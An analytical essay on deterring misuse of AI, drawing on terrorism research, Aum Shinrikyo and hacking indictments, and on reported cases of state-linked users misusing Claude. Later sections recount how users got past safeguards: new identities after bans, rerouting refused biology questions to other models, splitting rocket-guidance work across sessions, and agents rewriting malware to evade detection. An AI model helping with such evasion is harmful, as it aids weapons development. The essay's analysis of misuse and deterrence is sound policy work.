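Trager and Zagorcheva illustrate the point with Hezbollah, the Lebanese militant group. When Israel bombarded southern Lebanon in 1996, 400,000 people fled north, but Hezbollah kept firing rockets. It then accepted an agreement not to attack targets inside Israel, while continuing to fight Israeli forces in Lebanon. Trager and Zagorcheva thought the agreement had generally held, and they attributed such restraint to a group's fear of losing the ability to pursue its cause. In July 2006, a few months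 after their article appeared, Hezbollah raided across the border, and in the war that followed it fired thousands of rockets into Israel.

Trager and Zagorcheva use the term "temporary deterrence" for restraint that doesn't last. A group that fears retaliation may hold back while it builds up its capabilities for a larger strike. The pause helps the government only if the government uses the time to find and weaken the group. Trager and Zagorcheva doubt that terrorists will wait very long, because preparations for a larger attack can be discovered.

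Attackers who want attention may gain something even from failure. If a failed attempt is worth 20 to an attacker, giving up is the better choice only if the chance of discovery is at least 88%. If it is worth 30 or more, giving up is never the better choice, however likely discovery is. The value of a failed attempt depends largely on how it fails. A bomb that doesn't go off in a crowded station will be front-page news, whereas an arrest after a few weeks of questions to a chatbot may get only a paragraph. The police could deny these attackers publicity by keeping early arrests quiet, but then other would-be attackers wouldn't learn that monitoring leads to arrests.

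### Aum Shinrikyo and the fear of a raid

Fear of discovery affected the weapons programme of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that it should hasten the apocalypse. In 2011 Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and his colleagues published a study of the cult based on interviews with leading members, some of them on death row. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that research, summarises its findings in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

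In early 1990, after a humiliating defeat in parliamentary elections, Asahara ordered his followers to produce botulinum toxin, an extremely potent poison. They sprayed large amounts of liquid from trucks near Japan's parliament, Narita airport and two American naval bases. Nobody seems to have fallen ill, and the police didn't notice.

That autumn the police arrested three of the cult's leaders for fraud in a land purchase, unaware that the cult was building a chemical weapons plant on the land. According to a key member, the cult took the arrests as a sign that a raid was imminent and dismantled both its chemical and its biological facilities. It did not resume biological work until 1992.

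The fear of a raid interrupted the programme of a group that wanted to bring about the end of the world. Heavier penalties could hardly have done this, because members could already be sentenced to death for murdering a lawyer, his wife and their baby son. But the leaders may have feared arrest for those murders as much as the loss of their weapons, so we can't tell from this episode whether the prospect of failure or of punishment deterred them. The biological programme had also produced nothing that worked, which made it easier to give up.

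The interruption did not last. Bleek attributes the restart to Asahara's whims rather than any particular event. He also notes that the lack of consequences for earlier crimes emboldened the cult, much as an undetected offence lowers a young offender's estimate of the risk. The police had caused the pause by accident and did not know they had two years to take advantage of it.

The cult also chose not to order bacteria from established collections, presumably because it feared that investigators could trace the purchase after an attack. It looked for other sources instead, and its botulinum and anthrax attacks most likely failed because it never had a dangerous strain. If so, fear of leaving a record pushed the cult toward an inferior substitute and may have saved many lives. But Bleek thinks the programme had so many other weaknesses that it would probably have failed anyway.

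In 1993, the cult sprayed its anthrax preparation from the roof of a building in a residential neighbourhood. Neighbours complained about the smell and the police took samples, but nobody tested them until 1995. Bleek blames inept policing and strict legal protections for religious organisations for the cult's relative impunity.

Aum had meanwhile developed chemical weapons, which eventually replaced its failed biological ones. In 1994 it released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto. According to the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan, the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun reported on January 1, 1995, that sarin residue had been found in the soil near one of the cult's buildings. Such reports convinced the leadership that a raid might be coming. According to *Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, by Japan's Ministry of Justice, Asahara ordered the release of sarin on the Tokyo subway to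 prevent it. The attack on March 20 killed 13 people and injured more than 5,800. Two days later the police raided 25 of the cult's centres, according to EBSCO, a reference publisher.

The same fear therefore made the cult stop in 1990 and attack in 1995. By 1995 it had a weapon that worked, and a raid would have taken it away. Holding back also no longer seemed likely to help. In 1990 the cult could hope that the police would find nothing and leave it alone, but in 1995 it expected a raid whatever it did, so the threat gave it a reason to hurry.

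An AI provider could make the same mistake on a smaller scale. A banned user learns that someone has noticed. Early in a plot, that may be enough to discourage them, but someone who already has a weapon may decide to use it before the police arrive. When a case looks both serious and advanced, the provider has reason to contact the police before closing the account, while still blocking dangerous answers.

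### When one method becomes harder

Aum switched from biological to chemical weapons because its biological weapons failed. Attackers can also switch methods because a security measure works. Landes estimated how many hijackings airport screening prevented, but a terrorist who can't get a gun onto a plane can still kidnap someone.

Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, tested whether terrorists substitute one kind of attack for another. Using quarterly figures on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988, they estimated how each kind of attack changed when a new policy began, while allowing the different kinds to influence one another over time. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings and incidents involving diplomats fell, but kidnappings, assassinations and hostage sieges rose. Fortifying embassies reduced sieges in the long run but increased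 assassinations. The Reagan administration's "get tough" policy, which included two new laws in 1984 and an air raid on Libya in 1986, had no noticeable long-term effect on attacks against American interests.

Enders, in the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, compares terrorist groups to businesses with scarce resources. When one kind of attack requires more resources, the groups switch to a similar kind. Becker's model predicts the same for anyone who compares an offence with the alternatives.

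A later review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley pooled five studies of airport security. According to CrimeSolutions's summary, better security led to about six fewer hijackings in each period studied and about seven more attacks of other kinds. The combined effect was not statistically significant. Taken at face value, the figures suggest that metal detectors changed the kinds of attacks terrorists carried out without reducing the total number.

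There are reasons not to take these estimates quite so literally. Four of the five studies used data from 1968 to 1988, so they probably measured many of the same events. Anything else that changed in early 1973 could also have affected the estimates. Counting attacks also treats a hijacking with 150 people on board as equal to the murder of one diplomat, so the total harm could have fallen while the number of attacks stayed the same. Conversely, according to America's National Science Foundation (NSF), Sandler concluded that when terrorists bypassed protected buildings and attacked people instead, there may have been fewer incidents but more harm to people.

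Stronger security does not always displace attacks to other places. After September 11, tighter security inside the United States might have pushed terrorists to attack Americans abroad. Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2018), in *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism*, examined attacks from 1994 to 2013 and found a significant fall both at home and abroad. One explanation they give is that most foreign groups hostile to the United States are busy with local conflicts, and few can operate far from home. The wars and arrests that followed September 11 could also have reduced attacks in both places, which would hide some displacement.

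These results probably differ largely because some attackers had better alternatives than others. Someone with a gun and a few accomplices can take hostages in an office almost as easily as on a plane, but organising an attack on another continent requires money, travel and contacts. Better evidence may be slow to come. A Public Safety Canada summary of counter-terrorism research found almost no high-quality evaluations.

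### Leaving a monitored model

A person who fears one provider's monitoring could use another provider, an open-weight model or no AI. Another provider may have weaker safeguards, as Zhipu's employees judged when they switched models. Open-weight models are a more serious problem for deterrence because they come with no monitoring.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

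Neither figure measures ability in biology. Raschka used general benchmark scores, and a model can do well on mathematics and programming without being much help in a laboratory. A developer might also remove hazardous biology from the training data while leaving other abilities intact. The lag for biological weapons could therefore be longer or shorter than three months.

Even an accurate estimate of the lag in months would not show how much an attacker loses by switching from a closed model to an open-weight one. If last spring's closed models already gave a novice all the help a model can give, an attacker loses nothing by switching to an open-weight model that matches them. If the newest closed model is the first that can guide a novice through a crucial step, the same lag matters a great deal, at least until open-weight models catch up. An attacker prepared to spend years on a plot could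 wait for that, though each month of waiting gives relatives or the police another chance to find out.

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) proposes assessing misuse in three stages: whether a system could help with a particular harm, how well it does so, and whether people use it that way in practice. The second stage includes how much the system improves on other methods. That comparison matters here because monitoring one model can make a displaced attacker less dangerous only to the extent that the model is better than whatever the attacker uses instead.

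Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of success with the best model if nobody is monitoring it, 4% with an open-weight model and 2% without AI. Suppose also that the provider has an 80% chance of discovering the plot in time, and that the police then end it.

| What the attacker does | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Uses the best model, with no monitoring | 5% |
| Uses the best model despite the monitoring | 1% |
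| Switches to an open-weight model | 4% |
| Carries on without AI | 2% |
| Gives up | 0% |

Monitoring protects the public more when the attacker's substitute for the provider's model is weaker. Without monitoring, the attacker would have a 5% chance of succeeding. If the attacker switches to the open-weight model, the chance is 4%, so monitoring has reduced the danger by a fifth. If the attacker distrusts all AI and carries on without it, the danger falls by more than half.

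Forcing a plotter to use a slower substitute can help stop the plot even if the substitute works equally well in the end. If the police have a 3% chance each month of discovering a plot by other means, they have a 17% chance of finding one that takes six months and a 42% chance of finding one that takes 18. The plotter also has more time to lose interest, run out of money or quarrel with an accomplice.

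The comparison is different for an attacker whom the provider would have caught. This person would have only a 1% chance of success using the best model despite the monitoring, so fear of discovery makes them four times as likely to succeed by driving them to the open-weight model. More generally, attackers who care only about success and judge the risks correctly leave a monitored model only when leaving improves their chances, so the public would have been safer if they had stayed.

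Attackers who overestimate the risk of discovery may choose the model that gives them a lower chance of success. If the real chance of discovery were 10%, an attacker using the monitored model would have a 4.5% chance of success. One who believed the chance of discovery was 50% would switch to the open-weight model, where the chance of success is 4%. Scaring attackers therefore helps a provider most when it catches few of them. A provider that catches most attackers has more to lose by scaring them away. The gain from attackers who abandon their plans altogether could still outweigh that loss, but nobody has measured how many do.

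If an attacker switches to a substitute as good as the monitored model, the chance of success stays at 5%, and the provider can no longer see the attacker or warn anyone. The provider would see only a fall in dangerous requests in its own records. To repeat Enders and Sandler's test, researchers would need to know whether misuse rose elsewhere when one company tightened its monitoring. For hacking and fraud, several providers could compare their figures before and after the change, and victims' reports would reveal some of the attacks that used other tools. But a person who moves a biological plot to an open-weight model may not appear in any figures until the attack.

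## State-backed users of AI

Becker's model assumes that the same person gets the benefit of an offence and bears the penalty. In a state programme, the government gets most of the benefit and the person using the AI bears most of the penalty. Suppose a ministry wants a virologist to use a foreign company's AI model, and the virologist has a 20% chance of being caught and would then lose 500. The expected loss is 100, so the ministry has to offer at least that much in pay, promotion or protection, which it will do if the project is worth 10,000 to it.

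The penalty then slightly raises what the programme must pay its scientists. A ministry that can dismiss scientists for refusing may not have to pay them extra at all. The penalty matters more when few people have the necessary skill and some of them would refuse any amount of money.

### Who pays when the state protects its own

Whether detection deters a state programme depends on whom it hurts and how much influence they have over the decision.

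| Party | What it can lose | Who can impose the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Reputation, trade, diplomatic goodwill | Other governments |
| Agency or laboratory | Secrecy, access to models, imported equipment, foreign partners | AI providers, suppliers, foreign governments |
| Contractor or reseller | Accounts, customers, money held abroad | AI providers, payment companies, foreign courts |
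| Individual scientist or officer | An account, travel, a career abroad | AI providers, foreign police, journals and universities |

The government is the hardest to punish. A provider can refuse to serve it, but Anthropic already doesn't offer Claude in some of the countries it worries about most, so a ban there only removes access that users were not supposed to have. Other governments can protest, expel diplomats or impose sanctions, but they can seldom hold a state legally responsible for what its contractors do. Chatham House's *Holding state-sponsored hackers and other cyber proxies to account* (2026) explains that a state is legally responsible for its own organs, such as a military intelligence agency. A private group's link to the state is much harder to prove, and governments are reluctant to invoke international law over hacking in any case.

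Foreign governments can sanction an agency, as Britain did in July 2025 with three units of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and 18 of its officers. Such measures would probably do more harm to a biological laboratory that buys machines and materials abroad than to hackers who need little beyond computers.

Contractors and resellers are easier to hurt because they work for money. In September 2025 RUSI, a British defence think tank, brought together officials and researchers from Britain, the United States and the European Union to assess sanctions against state hackers. *Sanctions won’t stop cyberattacks, but they can still “bite”*, published by Help Net Security, reports that participants thought sanctions worked best on the hosting companies, suppliers and private contractors that hackers rely on. Intelligence officers are less exposed, and DIGIT, a technology news site,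 reports from the same meeting that praise at home shields some of them from the effects of sanctions.

The United States has tried prosecuting individuals. Hinck and Maurer (2020), in *Persistent Enforcement*, counted 93 foreign nationals whom American prosecutors had publicly charged since 2014 over hacking or online influence operations with a known or suspected link to a foreign state. Police had arrested only 6% of them. Those arrested were outside the country whose interests they had served, such as an Iranian in Turkey and a Chinese national in Los Angeles. The rest can't safely visit countries that cooperate with American police. That restriction matters little to an officer who never planned to leave home, but it matters more to a virologist who attends conferences and works with foreign colleagues.

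### What happened after the bans

In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to study changes that could make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Chikungunya is spread by mosquitoes and can cause months of severe pain. Such gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities, can help develop both vaccines and weapons. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but they planned to work at a military institute.

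The request had come through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform hid its users' locations and reached Claude through a service that kept no record of their conversations. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the relays, and told the authorities and other AI companies. The platform's operator regained access within days and within weeks was developing the platform using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities.

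The operator responded more to blocked questions than to bans. Even before the bans, the platform sent questions to a competitor's model when Claude refused them. After the bans, the operator rerouted biology questions to more permissive models and wrote a test that failed if a forbidden question reached Claude. The classifier had made Claude useless for the most sensitive work, so the operator moved that work to other models. The chikungunya research continued, and Claude helped edit some of the results.

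Blocks also limited the help a researcher studying avian influenza could get from Claude. Over several weeks, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about work on how the virus adapts to mammals. Anthropic's stronger models block such work, so the researcher used only Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are in its weakest class. Anthropic estimates that these models gave limited help, mainly with planning and data analysis. The safeguards made the misuse less valuable but did not deter the researcher.

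Some users had obtained much of what they wanted by the time Anthropic banned them. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The context points to the Iran-backed Houthi movement, Volz writes in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, a New York Times article that also covers the other cases. The engineers hid the software's purpose and split the work across many sessions, and Claude's safeguards blocked many of their requests but not all. The engineers test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic banned them, but they had already built an offline simulation toolkit that worked without Claude.

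A consultant who apparently worked with Mali's intelligence service used Claude to help build a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system ran on local AI models, so Anthropic stopped further design work by closing the account but could not switch off the surveillance.

In terms of the earlier model, these users lost little of their gain when caught, which weakens deterrence. Deterrence is weaker still when a government can supply new accounts. The Alibaba operators' thousands of replacement accounts show how easily a large organisation can do this.

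The rules on location also remove marginal deterrence, since a scientist in a country Anthropic doesn't serve risks the same ban for a question about a vaccine as for one about a toxin. In two of the biology cases, which involved toxins and venoms, Anthropic closed the accounts because of where the users were, rather than because of their biology questions. Classifiers can still treat vaccine and toxin questions differently, but in these cases they let most of the work through because Anthropic had designed them to stop novices from making known weapons.

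### The programmes that never appear

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable potential for both helpful and harmful uses. Punishing everyone at those institutions would therefore mostly affect people doing harmless work.

The search and the case studies show that bans didn't keep some determined users away, but not how many others never tried. If 100 state laboratories wanted to use Claude for sensitive work and fear of detection kept 60 away, Anthropic could find at most 40. It could also find at most 40 if only 40 laboratories had ever been interested and none was afraid.

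Besides bans, governments have another reason to avoid foreign AI models. An American company may pass what it sees to the American government, which could do far more harm to a secret weapons programme than losing an account. Anthropic found that one Chinese military researcher used a model on an internal network alongside Claude while building software for planning attacks on air defences. The researcher may have kept the most sensitive material on the internal model, but cost or reliability could also explain the arrangement.

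If fear of disclosure keeps the most secret weapons programmes off Claude, it may only have moved their work to other tools. The users who remain visible would then be the less secretive ones, including many with nothing to hide.

A ban can also leave the provider knowing less, as it may have done in the Tumbler Ridge case. Anthropic notes that researchers sometimes reveal information useful for understanding and preparing for biological threats. But if the provider leaves the account open, it keeps helping the researcher unless its classifiers block everything dangerous. This trade-off is easier when the user has access only to a weak model, as in the influenza case.

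### Scientists who may not know

Anthropic does not assert that the scientists in its biology cases intended harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries, partly because identifying them could put them in danger. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, told the Times that the company doesn't know whether the chikungunya research "was meant to be weaponised", but that the military connection was concerning.

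Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official responsible for defence against nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, read Anthropic's findings before publication. He called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI, Volz reports. His description goes further than the published evidence. A military institute may study a dangerous virus to protect soldiers from it, and the treaty that bans biological weapons allows defensive research.

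The Soviet Union exploited this ambiguity. Biopreparat presented itself as a civilian biotechnology organisation, and most of its researchers did not know they were helping to develop biological weapons. Ken Alibek, its first deputy director, defected to the United States in 1992 and described colleagues who learned the real purpose only after being promoted into an inner circle.

Secrecy of this kind protects a programme from deterrence in two ways. Scientists who believe the project will produce a vaccine don't think they are committing a crime, and will answer a reviewer's questions honestly. The officials who know the purpose never need to use the AI model themselves. Threats to punish users therefore apply to scientists who know too little to reveal the plan, rather than to the officials who could cancel it.

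Deniability also makes exposure less damaging to the government. If another country publishes the grant application, officials can point to its medical aims. To convince others, the accuser may need evidence from inside the programme, such as orders to fill munitions. A chatbot's records are unlikely to contain such evidence.

The threat of a ban can still influence scientists who suspect a project's real purpose. Someone who notices that the project has no plausible medical use might ask to leave if staying could end their foreign career. But a government can guard against that by dividing the work so that each scientist sees only a harmless-looking part.

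### The Chinese hacking indictments

Publicly identifying state hackers is the closest tested substitute for punishing them. In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with stealing secrets from companies including Westinghouse and U.S. Steel, the first time the United States had publicly charged anyone with hacking for a foreign state. The following month, Canadian police arrested Su Bin, a Chinese businessman who had helped military hackers steal data on American military aircraft. According to Hinck and Maurer, later reporting suggested that Chinese officials took the arrest more seriously than the officers' indictment.

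In September 2015, while the Obama administration was preparing sanctions, the presidents of the United States and China agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the theft of intellectual property through hacking to give its companies a commercial advantage. The agreement did not cover ordinary spying.

The security company FireEye tracked 72 groups that it suspected of operating from China or supporting Chinese interests. It documented more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* reports that some Obama officials saw the drop as proof that their approach had worked.

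The timing only partly supports them. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) dates the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, so the agreement can't have started it. The indictment came at about the right time, but so did President Xi Jinping's reorganisation of the armed forces and his campaign against officials who used state resources for their own purposes. FireEye thinks these reforms, public exposure and American pressure all contributed.

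FireEye could also count only the break-ins it found. One sceptic quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Are China's hackers shying away from US targets?* said the sample was small. Hackers may also have learned to hide better. Hiding would explain the whole fall from 70 to five only if the share of break-ins that FireEye noticed dropped by 93%. If the true number fell by three-quarters, a 71% drop in that share would explain the rest. Some of the decline was probably real, but nobody can tell how much.

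*Attribution by Indictment*, a law journal essay, cites a newspaper report from November 2015 that China was moving commercial hacking from the army to a civilian agency. By late 2017 and early 2018, researchers were again reporting more theft of trade secrets, and some attributed the increase to the Ministry of State Security taking over from the army. In December 2018, American prosecutors charged two hackers linked to the ministry over a 12-year campaign, and the United States accused China of breaking the agreement.

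In November 2017, US prosecutors unsealed charges against three employees of Boyusec, a Chinese contractor that security researchers had linked to China's Ministry of State Security. Hinck and Maurer report that the company disbanded a month later. This fits the view that contractors are easier to hurt than governments, but the ministry could hire other contractors, and Boyusec's staff may have found similar work.

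At best, then, American pressure reduced theft for a few years. That would have been valuable, but the pressure included a threat of sanctions against a government that wanted good relations with the United States, and the charges alone were a much weaker threat.

### Deterrence or a lesson in hiding

James Lewis, an American cybersecurity policy expert, said in November 2015 that the indictments had "an amazing effect in China". By 2024 he was much less hopeful about publicly blaming states for attacks. "You know it's them, and they know you're not going to do anything," he said, as quoted in OODA Loop (2024).

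Those who favour exposure argue that it has consequences for hackers and their governments even without an arrest. The named officers lose the freedom to travel, their employers may have to replace them, and governments that dislike embarrassment may restrain their hackers. According to SC Magazine's *Indictments of alleged foreign hackers have merit even without an arrest*, Adam Hickey, a Justice Department official, asked what message foreign hackers would take if there were no criminal charges. His former colleague John Carlin, who oversaw the first charges, said that criminal action alone "was never the strategy", according to FCW's *DOJ official says 'name and shame' is one piece of the puzzle* (2019).

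In *The Failure of the United States’ Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy*, Goldsmith and Williams (2018) reply that these costs are tiny compared with the billions that China gains from stolen technology. They attribute the apparent slowdown mainly to better concealment and to Xi's crackdown on unauthorised hacking. They also think that naming a culprit without punishing anyone can invite more attacks, because it reveals the victim's losses and unwillingness to respond.

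Harsher measures can harm the country that imposes them, and governments can hesitate to punish a state that is able to retaliate against their companies. Goldsmith and Williams cite a report that the Trump administration considered financial sanctions alongside the December 2018 charges, but that the treasury secretary blocked them for fear of upsetting trade talks with China.

Russia seems even less sensitive to embarrassment. According to American charges, GRU officers responded to international investigations of a nerve-agent poisoning in Britain and doping in Russian sport by hacking the investigators. Hinck and Maurer see this as a sign that naming and shaming put pressure on Russia, but the pressure led to more hacking. They also conclude that criminal charges have not hurt states enough to make them stop. They see more value in disrupting hackers' work and their relations with the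 governments that use them.

The evidence that groups learn from exposure to hide their activity better is also mixed. FireEye describes one Chinese group that replaced many of its tools after a public report on one of them in 2014, and gave some of the new ones features to avoid detection. Another group changed nothing for two years. A third seems to have stopped attacking organisations in the United States, but went on to break into others in Taiwan, India and Japan.

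*Can IOCs Impose Cost?* (Bouwman, Ethembabaoglu and colleagues, 2025) tested the claim that exposure makes hackers waste resources on replacing their tools. When security companies expose a campaign, they often publish technical traces, such as the internet addresses that the attackers used. The researchers searched records of real network traffic for these traces, from up to 150 days before publication to up to 150 days after. Attackers had already abandoned most of the exposed resources by the time the companies published them, so publication deprived them of little they still needed.

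AI may make it even easier for state-backed groups to replace tools that have been exposed. Anthropic describes a Russian spying operation that used AI agents to check whether security products recognised its malicious software. If they did, the agents rewrote the software until it went undetected. Replacing tools after a public report once took programmers weeks, but it might take such a group only a little computing time.

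Having to hide slows hackers down, because they must use new equipment for each operation and avoid foreign travel. Chatham House finds that takedowns, sanctions and prosecutions have done real harm to the groups that hack for Russia, but that these groups soon rebuild and the measures have not produced lasting deterrence. Hurel and Mott (2025), in *Rethinking cyber deterrence in a multipolar world*, consider it unclear whether deterrence measures have reduced hostile activity. Exposure has more often changed how states hack than whether they hack, and it worked best on China when the accuser also threatened something that China's leaders valued.

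Anthropic only partly exposed the cases involving biological research. The scientists and their employers may recognise themselves in the published cases and learn how the company noticed them, but they face no public embarrassment because they weren't named. The governments that received the details could still apply pressure in private. The choice is hard to fault, because the scientists' intent was uncertain and publishing their names might have ruined innocent people. But it makes the cases a poor test of whether exposure deters misuse.

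In the chikungunya case, research materials that Anthropic saw after the bans emphasised the functions that the altered virus lost rather than those it gained. The researchers may have been disguising the work, or they may have been describing a different part of it.

### Letting in only trusted scientists

Weber instead concludes from the biology cases that companies should limit models with this level of biological ability to trusted researchers. He says that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop banned biological weapons, which "makes it imperative that we deny their researchers access". His argument doesn't depend on fear of punishment, because if a state laboratory can't get the model, it doesn't matter whether a ban would frighten its staff.

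Anthropic also favours vetting for such work, because a classifier strict enough to stop every dangerous use of a toxin would also stop work on painkillers. Under trusted access, the company checks the person and their institution, gives approved users the more dangerous capabilities, and keeps records to detect misuse later. Like other identity checks, vetting would make a banned account harder to replace.

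Legitimate scientists who fail the checks or never apply go without access. Suppose 20,000 biologists seek access, and 20 of them work for hidden weapons programmes. If the checks turn away 80% of those 20 and 3% of the others, they refuse 16 people from weapons programmes and about 600 legitimate scientists. Refusing the 600 may be worthwhile if one of the 16 could have started a pandemic. But some of the 600 might have been working on vaccines, and even scientists who pass have to wait while the company checks them.

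The refusals would probably affect some researchers more than others. A scientist at a small institute in a tropical country may find it harder to prove who she is than a professor at a famous American university, who can do so easily, although chikungunya is a more pressing problem in the tropics and, by Anthropic's account, has no licensed treatment. Excluding whole countries would be simpler, but most of the 35 research efforts that Anthropic found at adversarial state institutions were ordinary science. Susan Monarez, a former director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who also read the findings early, told the Times that AI could bring life-saving medical breakthroughs but could also let malicious users "hide in plain sight".

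Vetting can also miss a weapons programme disguised as civilian research, as Biopreparat was. A company can confirm that a scientist works at a civilian institute, but it can't easily discover a purpose that the institute hides from its own staff. The company can reduce this risk by asking for evidence of outside oversight, such as inspections and publications, or by approving a specific project instead of a person. Both measures would add to the burden on honest laboratories.

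States that can't get access to AI systems may build their own. According to a RUSI commentary, some countries respond to sanctions and export controls by developing alternative technology that Western intelligence services find harder to observe. The same could happen with AI if state laboratories moved to government-run models.
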